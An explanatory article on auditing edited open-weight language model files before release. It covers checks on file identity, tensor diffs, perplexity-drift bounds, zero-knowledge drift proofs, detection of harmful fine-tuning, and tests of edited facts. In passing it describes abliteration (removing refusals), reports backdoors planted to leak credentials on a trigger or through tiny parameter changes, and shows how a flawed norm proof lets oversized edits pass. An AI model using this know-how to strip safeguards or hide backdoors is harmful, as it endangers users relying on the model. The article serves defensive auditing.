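# Auditing Edited Model Files Before Release: Perplexity-Drift Bounds and Other Checks

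## Edited model files and the case for auditing them

A language model predicts the next piece of a text using billions of stored numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running it over a very large body of text and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes weights as the numerical values that a model has learned to meet its developers' objective. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them as "open-weight" models that anyone can download, run and alter.

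Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them after training to correct a fact, remove a behaviour or fit the model onto cheaper hardware. A deliberate change of this kind is an edit, and the unedited model is the baseline model. The editor delivers an edited model file, which is usually a folder despite its name. Most of the folder's size comes from the weights, which are stored as a long list of named grids of numbers (tensors). The folder also contains the tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) that the model processes; the configuration, which describes how the tensors fit together; and the prompt template, which wraps a user's message in the format used in training.

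*BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for editing model files, reports that researchers and developers now routinely merge, prune and convert these files, usually with custom Python code that makes the changes hard to audit or reproduce. NTIA points out that developers cannot withdraw weights after releasing them, because people who have downloaded a copy can pass it on by other routes. An audit after release can lead to a warning and a better second version, but the first version stays in circulation, so edited files should be audited before release.

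### A correction to one drug interaction

A fictional supplier of pharmacy software builds on an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. It discovers that the model generates advice that people may take the antibiotic clarithromycin with the cholesterol drug simvastatin. They should not, because the combination can cause serious muscle damage. The supplier corrects this one fact with a rank-one change to one matrix and wants to publish the edited file for others to use.

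Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and tested it on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They first looked for where the model recalls a fact. They ran it on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with noise added to the subject's name so that it no longer gave the right answer, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time. Part of the recovery came from middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name. In those layers, the effect at that token came mostly from the MLP, the block in each layer that processes each token position separately.

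ROME then treats one matrix W in such a block as a lookup table, in which a key vector goes in and a value vector comes out. The edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key k\* for the subject, by averaging the block's internal activity over about 50 short texts that end in the subject's name.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new answer, with a penalty for disturbing what it otherwise predicts about the subject.
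3. Replace W by W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*) and C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text.

The edit is called "rank-one" because the added part is one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers. The new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which measures how much the two keys overlap. The formula keeps these shifts small only on average, over text that resembles Wikipedia, and does not protect any particular neighbouring fact.

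A rank-one change can also alter many weights. In a model of this size, the matrix might have 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. The column and row that define the change together hold 18,432 numbers, but their product alters up to 58.7 million weights, a little under 1% of the model.

Across 10,000 test records, Meng and colleagues found that a model edited with ROME gave the new answer on the edited statement 99.8% of the time, against 22.2% for the unedited model. But ROME inserts one fact at a time and in only one direction. For a pharmacist, this means that a model that has learned to warn about clarithromycin when asked about simvastatin may still miss the warning when the question starts from clarithromycin.

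### Other kinds of edit

ROME is one of the locate-then-edit methods, which find the weights that seem to hold a fact and recompute them directly. Others include MEMIT, which writes many facts at once across several layers, and AlphaEdit, which is designed to keep the change away from directions that other knowledge uses.

In fine-tuning, the older and broader approach, the editor resumes training on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, a variant that takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix. The product of each pair has a low rank, such as 16, while ROME's update has rank one. The editor can then add these products to the original matrices, which leaves no separate adapter in the file to inspect or remove. Editors also blend whole models. For instance, Barmina and colleagues mixed 40%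 of a base model's weights with 60% of its instruction-following version's.

Other edits, called pruning, remove weights or entire components to save memory and time. One recipe that Barmina and colleagues reproduced on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model keeps only the first 24 layers, and another cuts a quarter of the attention heads and MLP channels from a range of layers. "Abliteration" removes a model's refusal of harmful requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files. The editor usually finds a direction in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusal and subtracts it from many matrices. Each subtraction is also a rank-one change. The same kind of change can therefore correct what a model says about a drug interaction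 or remove its safeguards, so the rank of an edit is a poor guide to how much behaviour it alters.

Finally, quantization stores the weights as lower-precision numbers. Eight billion weights take about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The editor intends no change in behaviour, but rounding slightly changes almost every weight. Even less drastic arithmetic can alter weights. When Barmina and colleagues halved the weights of four small models and then doubled them, this restored the original values exactly in 32-bit precision but not in 16-bit.

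### Declared scope and out-of-edit behaviour

Whether a change counts as damage depends on what the editor meant to change. The developer states this in the declared scope, which specifies the behaviour that should change and the weights that the edit touches. Our supplier might declare that the model will now advise against taking clarithromycin with simvastatin, however the user words the question, and that only one named matrix differs from the baseline. Out-of-edit behaviour is everything the model does on inputs outside that scope, including advice on other antibiotics and other cholesterol drugs, refusals, arithmetic and French grammar.

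The supplier should word the scope carefully and state it early. For example, it presumably wants the answer to "Which antibiotics should a patient on simvastatin avoid?" to change, so the scope should clearly include that question. A developer who sets the scope after seeing the results can include whatever happened to change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) prevents this by having the developer commit to a region of inputs before training and publish a hash of it, a short fingerprint that exposes later alterations. The paper also reports how much of the model's traffic the region covers, because a check whose scope includes every possible input can never fail and is therefore uninformative.

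Their measurements give a good reason to check edited models. They compared models before and after an update on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. When LoRA updates targeted a subject area or a policy, only about 7–36% of the decisions that changed were inside the declared scope. One medical update changed 9.9% of the out-of-scope decisions but raised out-of-scope accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, because the gains and losses mostly cancelled.

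Those updates were much broader than the correction of a single fact, so we should not apply the percentages to our supplier. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to the supplier's case. In its example, an edit makes a model answer that the basketball player Klay Thompson has changed teams. The edit gets full marks for success and for locality, the degree to which answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. But when asked about Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry, who had spent his whole career at one club, the edited model answers that he won a championship at another. The pharmaceutical equivalent would be an edited model that gives the right warning about simvastatin but now has an undetected error about a related drug, either a wrong warning or the loss of a correct one.

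Gu and colleagues then measured how much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated or rephrased. On LLaMA3-8B, which is about the size of the supplier's model, single ROME edits raised this variation by 44% to 58%, depending on the dataset. Variation is a sign of a problem, but it doesn't measure how many answers are wrong, and their comparison with human judges used only 20 main questions. Still, the increase suggests that the standard scores make an edit look better than it is.

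### Log-loss, perplexity and the drift bound

Nobody can test an edited model on every question outside the edit. Perplexity is attractive because it summarizes in one number how well the model predicts a long ordinary text, and the text itself supplies the right answers.

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The log-loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, measured in nats. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean log-loss over the text, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

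Suppose a text continues with the three tokens "take", "with" and "food", and the edit has made the model slightly worse at the last of them:

| Token | Baseline probability | Baseline log-loss | Edited probability | Edited log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| with | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| food | 0.125 | 2.079 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Mean | | 1.386 | | 1.461 |
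| Perplexity | | 4.00 | | 4.31 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the baseline model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. The perplexity ratio divides the edited model's perplexity by the baseline's on the same text, which gives 4.31 / 4.00, or about 1.077. The ratio also equals the exponential of the difference in mean log-loss, here exp(0.074), so one can calculate it without computing either perplexity.

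A perplexity-drift bound is a maximum for this ratio on a named body of text. InvarLock's *Assurance Case Overview (v1.0)*, which documents a toolkit for checking weight edits, sets the maximum at 1.10 or 1.05, depending on the tier, plus a small tolerance. The toy edit above would pass at 1.10 but fail at 1.05 unless the tolerance covered the excess.

A perplexity-drift bound should name the text it was measured on, because a ratio of 1.02 on encyclopedia articles applies only to encyclopedia articles. The supplier should also exclude test text that repeats the error the edit was meant to correct, since a successfully edited model should be worse than the baseline at predicting that text. An example is a page that recommends clarithromycin with simvastatin, when the edit was made to correct that recommendation.

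### What an auditor would ask

An auditor who received the supplier's file would have these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Is this the file that the supplier means to publish, does it derive from the baseline it names, and does it differ in that one matrix only?
2. Does the model now give the right warning, in wordings and contexts that the supplier did not use to make the edit?
3. Does the perplexity ratio stay under the stated bound, once one allows for the limited amount of test text?
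4. Does any mathematical guarantee about the changed weights hold for inputs that nobody tested?
5. What sort of damage could the edit do without moving perplexity?
6. What has happened to behaviour outside the scope, from advice on related drugs to the refusal of dangerous requests?
7. Do the results justify release, refusal or further tests, and what may the supplier then claim about safety?
8. What do laws and standards require of a company that modifies a model and publishes it?
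9. How much does a pass on all of this leave open?

An audit checks the file's identity first, because test results are worthless if they belong to another file. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA give users of open-weight models the same advice: "establish provenance before behavior".

We found no established standard that prescribes this whole audit, though one may exist, and the area is changing. The closest guide is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), written for auditors of organisations that develop and distribute models, including fine-tuned ones. The newest addition is Model Risk Bench, a suite of shared risk definitions, evaluations and training methods that NVIDIA launched on 1 December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA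 and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

The audit therefore combines parts that different groups built for different purposes. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) has a framework for signing model files so that a recipient can verify where they came from. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) offers cryptographic proofs that a change to the weights stayed within a limit on its size, its rank or the number of weights it touched. InvarLock tests perplexity, and the literature on fact editing includes tests of the edited statement. The check on the declared scope has the least earlier work to draw on. Usama and Qadir knew of no earlier method that could show that an update to a language model had changed its behaviour only where the developer declared it would. Their own certificates work for decisions such as multiple-choice answers but fail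 on open-ended chat, which is how most people would consult a pharmacy model.

Developers of open-weight models generally set a low standard for the people who edit their models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices they propose for open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

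## Checking which file it is and what changed in it

The pharmacy supplier sends the auditor a folder, names the baseline model and declares that it changed one matrix. The auditor can check all of this without running the model. The checks take little compute, and most give an exact answer because they compare stored bytes instead of sampling the model's behaviour.

### Hashes and signatures

The auditor starts by hashing every file in the folder. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. If the auditor's hashes match the supplier's list, both hold the same files. The list should cover the whole folder, so the comparison also catches an added or missing file. Barmina and colleagues found while testing their editing tool that an interrupted save can leave a partial model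 on disk, so missing files are a practical risk.

An attacker who can replace the file can usually also replace a hash published next to it. The supplier should therefore sign the list of hashes with a private key, so that anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved these exact files, but not that the files are safe. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

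The auditor should also check the baseline against hashes from the original developer. Otherwise, a supplier who unknowingly started from a tampered copy would pass every later comparison.

Microsoft and NVIDIA put provenance first because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," as quoted by Help Net Security. Their guidance does not rule out unsigned models, but it tells organisations to record the integrity of each one as an open risk. An experiment in the same article supports this order. ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which made the model disclose project credentials when the trigger appeared. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it by chance, but comparing the model's file hashes with those of Alibaba's originals would reveal the alteration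 immediately.

Opening a model file can also be dangerous. Researchers at F5 Labs point out that an untrusted file in Pickle, a common model format, can run arbitrary code when loaded. The auditor should ask for a data-only format, such as safetensors, or open the file on an isolated machine.

Some developers may also offer a log of how they made the edit. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a log in *AuditableLLM*. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can rewrite an old entry undetected. Keeping the log slowed training by 5.7% in their experiments. Such a log is good evidence that the entries haven't changed since they were written, but weaker evidence that the developer recorded every step truthfully. An auditor who has both the original and edited models can compare them directly, which requires less trust in the developer.

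### Comparing the weights tensor by tensor

Whole-file hashes can't locate an edit. Developers usually split the weights of a large model across several files, and saving them with a different split changes the hashes even if every weight stays the same. So the auditor has to compare the tensors themselves:

1. List the name, shape and number format of every tensor in both models, and account for any difference.
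2. Compare each pair of tensors byte by byte.
3. Where a pair differs, subtract the baseline tensor from the edited one and examine the difference.

A model of the supplier's size might have 291 tensors. The declared scope covers one of them, so the other 290 must be byte-identical to the baseline. If any of those differs, the declaration is false, and the auditor can send the file back without working out whether the extra change is harmful.

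Barmina and colleagues checked their own tool this way. They wrote a verifier that did not use the tool and compared tensor names, shapes, formats and bytes. All 679 output tensors passed, and the 664 tensors outside the declared edits were byte-identical to the originals. Auditors should use a separate verifier too, because a bug in an editing program could also affect its report of what it changed.

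The tool also records each edit as a short, readable plan, but a plan is no substitute for comparing the tensors. When AI coding agents reviewed edits, some of which contained a planted defect, their balanced accuracy was 94.2% with the plans and 95.0% with ordinary Python code, which was longer.

Byte comparison can't reveal other changes when an edit converts the whole model to another number format, because every converted tensor differs. The auditor can instead repeat the conversion on the approved 16-bit file with the same program and settings. If the result matches the supplier's file exactly, the conversion has not hidden any other change. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, ran a similar check on two fine-tuned versions of a 120-billion-weight NVIDIA model. They recomputed every adapted weight from the baseline and the saved adapter, and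 confirmed that all the other tensors and the configuration files were byte-identical to NVIDIA's release.

### The tokenizer, configuration and prompt template

A model can behave differently even if its weights are unchanged. For example, someone could add a sentence to the prompt template telling the model to keep its answers short and leave out warnings. This would affect every conversation that uses the template, but the tensor comparison would not detect it. A wrong setting in the configuration for how the model tracks token positions could ruin its handling of long documents, and swapping two entries in the tokenizer would make the model read one word as another.

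Our supplier declared no change to any of these files, so their hashes must match the baseline's. If a developer meant to change one, the declared scope should list the change, and the auditor should compare the two versions line by line. The template and configuration are short enough for a person to read in full. The auditor should also look for settings that make the loading software download and run extra code.

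The file's identity and changes need their own check because the perplexity test often runs on plain text without the prompt template. In that case, even a malicious template would leave the perplexity ratio at exactly 1.

### Three ways to limit a change

The auditor now knows where the weights changed and can compare this with the declared scope. A scope can also limit what kind of change the developer may make there. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* calls a permitted set of weight changes a drift class and defines three of them. Write Δ for the edited matrix minus the baseline matrix:

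- **A norm limit** caps the size of Δ. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The spectral norm is the most that Δ can stretch a vector of length 1, and it never exceeds the Frobenius norm.
- **A rank limit** caps the number of column-times-row products that one needs to build Δ.
- **A sparsity limit** caps the number of weights that differ.

These limits can disagree sharply about the same edit. Suppose a policy allows a Frobenius norm of up to 0.1, a rank of up to 8 and up to 10,000 changed weights. In exact arithmetic, each of these changes to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns breaks a different limit:

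| Change | Frobenius norm | Rank | Weights changed | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.00001 to every weight | 0.077 | 1 | 58,720,256 | Sparsity |
| Add 0.001 to each of the 4,096 weights on the diagonal | 0.064 | 4,096 | 4,096 | Rank |
| Add 10 to one weight | 10 | 1 | 1 | Norm |

The supplier's edit resembles the top row. It can alter every entry in the matrix, so a sparsity limit rejects it, but a rank limit accepts it. The supplier should therefore declare a rank limit, and also a norm limit because a rank-one change can be any size.

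A strict rank test would probably also reject the supplier's legitimate edit. ROME calculates a rank-one change, but the file stores the sum of the old matrix and that change, rounded to 16 bits. Each weight has its own small rounding error, so the difference between the two stored matrices will usually have a rank far higher than one.

The auditor can avoid this problem by asking the supplier for the column and the row. The auditor multiplies them, adds the product to the baseline matrix, rounds the result as the supplier specified, and compares it with the matrix in the file. An exact match shows that the file contains only the declared rank-one change and rounding.

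### Proving a limit when the weights are secret

Anyone can subtract two open-weight models. But a cloud company that fine-tunes a model for a customer may not want to show the weights to anyone, and what access an auditor should get is a separate question. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* addresses this case with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof for a norm limit works as follows:

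1. **Commitments.** The provider of the baseline publishes a commitment to its weights, and the editor publishes one for the edited weights. A commitment is a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, so neither party can swap them later.
2. **Random projections.** A public source of randomness supplies m lists of signs, with one +1 or −1 for each weight. For each list, the editor multiplies every entry of Δ by its sign and adds up the results to get a single number, z.
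3. **Threshold.** The editor commits to each z and proves two things about it in zero knowledge: that it follows from the committed weights, and that its size is at most a threshold τ.
4. **Verification.** The verifier reconstructs the signs and the threshold, checks every proof and accepts only if all of them hold.

A small example shows why random sums can be used to estimate the size of an edit. Suppose an edit changes two weights by 0.03 and −0.04, which gives a Frobenius norm of 0.05. We multiply each change by a random sign and add the results. The sum has size 0.01 if the signs match and 0.07 if they differ. The average of the squares of these sums is 0.0025, which is the square of the norm.

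An editor who knew the signs before choosing the edit could design a very large change for which every sum is close to zero. The paper lists the sign vectors among the public parameters, so anyone who implements the method must make sure nobody can predict them before the commitments are public.

#### An error about norms

The mathematics of the norm test has two problems. The paper states its limit, ε, in the spectral norm. But the result that it relies on, Hoeffding's inequality, uses the Frobenius norm:

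P(|z| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / 2‖Δ‖²), where ‖Δ‖ is the Frobenius norm.

The paper argues that the same inequality holds for the spectral norm because the spectral norm is never the larger of the two, but this reasoning is backwards. A smaller norm makes the right-hand side smaller, so the resulting bound is stronger than Hoeffding's inequality justifies.

The mistake would make the verifier reject permitted edits. With ε = 0.05, the limit in the paper's experiments, the policy allows a change that stretches each of 4,096 perpendicular directions by 0.05, because the change's spectral norm is 0.05. But its Frobenius norm is 3.2, which is 64 times larger, and the random sums will typically be about that size. The threshold is about 0.39, as the next calculation shows, so the edit is almost certain to fail.

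This problem is easy to fix by stating the limit in the Frobenius norm, as other parts of the paper already do. The problem doesn't affect an exact rank-one change, because the two norms are then equal.

#### How large a violation gets through

The second problem is more serious for an auditor, because it lets forbidden edits pass. The paper sets the threshold at τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)), where ε is the limit, m is the number of random sums and δ is the permitted probability of error. It makes m proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε² but doesn't specify the constant. If we take the constant to be 1, a limit of 0.05 and an error probability of 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion) give roughly 8,300 random sums and a threshold of 0.39, which is 7.8 times the limit.

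The threshold has to be well above the limit, or an honest edit would fail on one of its 8,300 sums by bad luck. But it also leaves a lot of room for dishonest ones:

- If a change is spread over many weights, its random sums roughly follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the Frobenius norm. At 10% over the limit, the chance that any of the 8,300 sums crosses the threshold is about one in 100 million. The change has to reach about 2.6 times the limit before the test catches it with the promised reliability.
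- If a change affects only one weight, the random sign doesn't alter its size. Every sum is then as large as the change itself, which passes with certainty until it exceeds 7.8 times the limit.

The paper reports that the test rejects any change more than 10% over the limit, with a chance of error below 2⁻³⁰. The published formula can't produce that result, so either the prototype uses a different test or the claim is wrong. The proof seems to misuse Hoeffding's inequality, which shows that large sums are rare, to argue that an oversized change will produce them.

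The paper also advises setting the limit at two to three times the norm of a legitimate update. On these figures, a spread-out change could grow to roughly five to eight times the normal size before the test reliably caught it. A better test would put the limit on the average of the squared sums, which estimates the squared norm directly. With 8,300 sums, the standard error is at most about 1.6%, small enough to detect a change that is 10% too large.

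The proofs for rank and sparsity rely on random algebraic checks and do not share this weakness, although rounding remains a problem for the rank proof. The running times and proof size look manageable. For a model with 7 billion weights, the prototype took 8.2 minutes to produce a full proof of 3.8 megabytes, and verifying it took about a third of a second.

#### Drift limits and behaviour

Even a perfect proof would cover only the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* states that its method does not certify behavioural or semantic safety, since a small change to the weights can have a disproportionate effect on what a model does. It presents the proofs as a way to narrow the range of possible modifications, complementing behavioural testing.

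I put little weight on the paper's argument that backdoors and the removal of safeguards usually require larger, denser or higher-rank changes than ordinary fine-tuning. Abliteration needs only rank-one changes. Help Net Security describes an attack called BadEngram, in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Both kinds of change could fall within the limits a careful developer might set for legitimate edits.

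### Looking for harmful training in the weights

Auditors can also look for signs of what an edit was for. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces a score called TRACE, which compares the weight changes in an unknown model with changes of known origin. Computing it requires the baseline and edited weights, but no training data or model outputs.

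TRACE compares the unknown weight change with two references, both made by fine-tuning the same baseline many times. Some copies learned to comply with harmful requests, some learned to refuse them, and others trained on ordinary chat, mathematics and code. The harmful reference is the average weight change from the first group, and the non-harmful reference combines the averages of the other two. TRACE then finds the mixture of the two references closest to the unknown change. The score is the harmful reference's share of that mixture, from 0 to 1. Four to eight runs of each kind worked almost as well as the full set of 16.

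One experiment makes it unlikely that the score detects only harmful subject matter. Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order, changing only whether the answers to harmful prompts complied or refused. TRACE separated the pairs with an AUROC of 0.988. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

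The main results depend on how much of the training data was harmful:

| Harmful share of training examples | AUROC against models with benign training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 |
| 2% | 0.843 |
| 5% | 0.995 |
| 10% or more | 1.000 |

These numbers are impressive, especially because each training set had only 100 examples, so 1% means a single harmful one. But an auditor has to choose a score above which a file counts as suspicious, and AUROC doesn't show how often harmless files would exceed that score. At the low harmful shares, the comparison used ten benign models per baseline, and scores from different baselines are on different scales, so they can't simply be pooled. Even if a cut-off flagged none of the ten, the false-alarm rate could still be up to 26% at 95% confidence.

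TRACE also fails on kinds of harm that its references do not represent. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers when a prompt contained a trigger word. The original score tended to rate these backdoored models as less harmful than the clean ones, and its AUROC of 0.232 was much worse than guessing. Adding 24 backdoored reference models for each baseline raised the AUROC to 0.721, but an auditor will rarely have that many examples of the attack that someone is trying to hide.

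In its default form, TRACE would be no use for checking our supplier's edit. It reads only the query and value matrices in the model's attention blocks, and the supplier changed a matrix in an MLP block. The matrices TRACE reads are unchanged, so the score is zero whatever the edit does. TRACE is better suited to a broad fine-tune from an editor whom the auditor doesn't fully trust. A high score there is a good reason to test further, but the auditor shouldn't shorten the behavioural tests because of a low one.

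### Auditing the file that people will use

Developers often test one version of a model and release another. They may test an edit at high precision and then round the weights for release, or test a separate adapter and then merge it into the model. An audit of the earlier version can be misleading, because rounding can remove most of a small edit.

Sandha and colleagues measured how many weights change when a LoRA adapter is merged into NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron model. The released weights use BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values are about 0.4% to 0.8% apart. A change must therefore be at least 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size, or rounding restores the old value. The median change in this adapter was only 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring values, and about 2.6% of the weights changed after merging.

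The surviving change had 34% of the intended size and pointed in a rather different direction (cosine similarity 0.26), so the merged model kept only about 9% (0.34 × 0.26) of the intended update along the direction that training had found. Merging the same adapter into NVIDIA's release with 8-bit and 4-bit weights preserved only 7% of the intended size, before accounting for direction. The weights stored in 4 bits did not change at all.

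The loss seems to have mattered in practice. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work at a command line, the baseline scored 63.3, a merged adapter with ordinary training scored 63.5, and a model trained to account for the rounding scored 69.1. These scores compare two training methods, not one adapter before and after merging, and Sandha and colleagues work for the company that released the better model. Still, the merged model loaded and ran without an error message, so a developer could easily miss that the edit had mostly disappeared.

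Their update was deliberately tiny, and larger ones survive rounding better. The supplier's correction might survive 16-bit rounding but be lost in a 4-bit version for cheaper hardware. Pharmacies would then download a model labelled as corrected that still recommends the dangerous combination. The supplier should therefore audit each version it publishes, and the audit report should list the hashes of the files it covers.

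Shipping the adapter as a separate file avoids the merge but creates other risks. On a smaller model, Sandha and colleagues found that rounding in this arrangement reduced the adapter to 0.4 to 0.5 times its proper strength. In another case, the serving software failed to apply an adapter to 80 of the 232 modules it was supposed to change, and gave no warning. The auditor should therefore run the later tests with the same software and settings that users will have.

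If a company hosts the model, its customers can't hash the file. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one possible answer, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. The weights stay encrypted until the host's processor supplies signed evidence about the software it is running. A key broker checks whether this evidence meets the conditions the model's builder approved, and releases the decryption key only if it does. In principle, this could link an approved file to the service that customers use.

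The standard is still a developer preview. Its 91 public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing them provides little information about a particular machine. A verifier also can't tell from a valid signature whether it was made with an authorised key or one that an attacker extracted from the hardware.

None of this helps once the supplier has published its weights, since anyone can then run them on any machine. Users can compare their copy with the signed hashes, but if someone has compressed or merged the model, the hashes will differ and the audit no longer applies.

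## Checking that the edit does what it declares

A model can still give the wrong advice even if its file contains exactly the declared change. The auditor therefore has to run the model, first on the questions the edit was meant to correct and then on closely related ones. Detecting damage to general abilities or safety behaviour requires other tests.

### A small test set

Researchers who edit facts usually look at four properties. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, list them as reliability (success on the edited prompt), generalization (success on paraphrases), portability (use of the new fact in reasoning) and locality. Suppose the supplier made its edit with the statement "An antibiotic that patients on simvastatin must avoid is", and "clarithromycin" as the new ending. A minimal test set would then have one prompt of each kind:

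| Kind | Prompt | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | An antibiotic that patients on simvastatin must avoid is | Clarithromycin |
| Paraphrase | I've got a chest infection and I'm on simvastatin. Is clarithromycin OK? | No, with the reason |
| Entailment | A patient on Zocor brings in a prescription for Biaxin. Can we dispense it as usual? | No, the two interact |
| Neighbour | Can a patient on simvastatin take amoxicillin? | Yes |

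Zocor and Biaxin are brand names for simvastatin and clarithromycin, so the third prompt tests whether the model can combine the new fact with information it had before the edit. A pharmacist should check the expected answers before anyone runs the model.

A real test set needs many prompts of each kind. Even if the model passes all 60 paraphrases, its true failure rate could be as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence), and this estimate holds only if the paraphrases resemble what users ask. Some prompts should start from clarithromycin, because ROME writes a fact in only one direction.

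An edit can work on the edited prompt but fail on paraphrases of it. Yang and colleagues tested a refined version of ROME with Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, the test set introduced with the original method. The model gave the new answer on 87.7% of the edited prompts but only 49.1% of the paraphrases. Some CounterFact paraphrases put an unrelated sentence before the question, which is a reasonable test because pharmacy customers do the same.

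The usual locality test, by contrast, is easy to pass. In one example from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the edit concerns the husband of the photographer Grete Stern, and the locality question is when a London clock tower was built. A ROME edit affects other outputs most where keys overlap, so other questions about simvastatin are more informative. Some should have a warning as the right answer, such as erythromycin with simvastatin, and some should have reassurance. Without the second kind, an edit that made the model warn against every antibiotic would pass.

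The auditor should report the four scores separately. *LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods, including GRACE, which keeps corrections in a separate memory. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, GRACE scored 1.00 on edited prompts, 1.00 on unrelated ones and 0.34 on paraphrases. The average of those three scores is 0.78, which hides the fact that the correction mostly fails when someone rewords the question.

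### Questions that need the opposite answer

All four kinds of prompt can miss a crude shortcut. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. When given the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models confidently answered "English". All nine editing methods tested failed on negated prompts, on all four datasets. Models edited with the statement that her mother language is *not* English also tended to answer "English" when asked what it was. Scores also dropped significantly when models were asked whether the new statement was true or false.

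Their explanation, still a hypothesis, is that these methods strengthen a link between the subject's name and the new answer but include no examples of when to withhold that answer. The failures themselves have been measured, and they would matter a great deal to our supplier, whose edit ties "simvastatin" to "clarithromycin". If the model has learned only that link, it might complete "An antibiotic that patients on simvastatin can safely take is" with "clarithromycin", which is the advice the edit was meant to remove.

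The test set therefore needs prompts like this one, along with true-or-false versions of the fact. The auditor should run them on the baseline too, because the model may have handled negation badly before the edit.

### Letting the model write the whole answer

Many published success rates are measured with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens each time it predicts the next one. Suppose the right answer is "No, this combination can damage your muscles", but the edited model would have opened with "Yes". The test counts one wrong token, replaces it with "No" and has the model predict the next token. The model can therefore be scored as correct on most of a sentence that it would never have written.

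Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions, removing this help and three other simplifications one at a time. The table shows the success rates of ROME, FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) and WISE (which stores edits in a side memory). Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | ROME | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test: bare question, teacher forcing, output cut to the length of the right answer, score by matching tokens | 98.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
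| Add task instructions to the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Another language model judges whether the answer is right | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The last change, scoring the full output, lowered ROME's score the most. The usual test ignores everything after the expected length, but the edited models often kept writing and repeated themselves or added errors. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one correctly answered "April 1st" but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". If a model used in a pharmacy should answer "No", adding "unless the dose is low" makes the answer wrong.

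The paper's main result is an average success rate of 38.5% across six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier work. The average somewhat understates ROME's performance, since ROME scored 58.5% while GRACE scored 1.2%. On a larger set of questions that Llama-3-8B had originally answered wrongly, ROME reached 69.1%. Together with the 55.6% in the table, this suggests that roughly 30–45% of such edits fail under realistic conditions, so the supplier's first attempt could easily fail.

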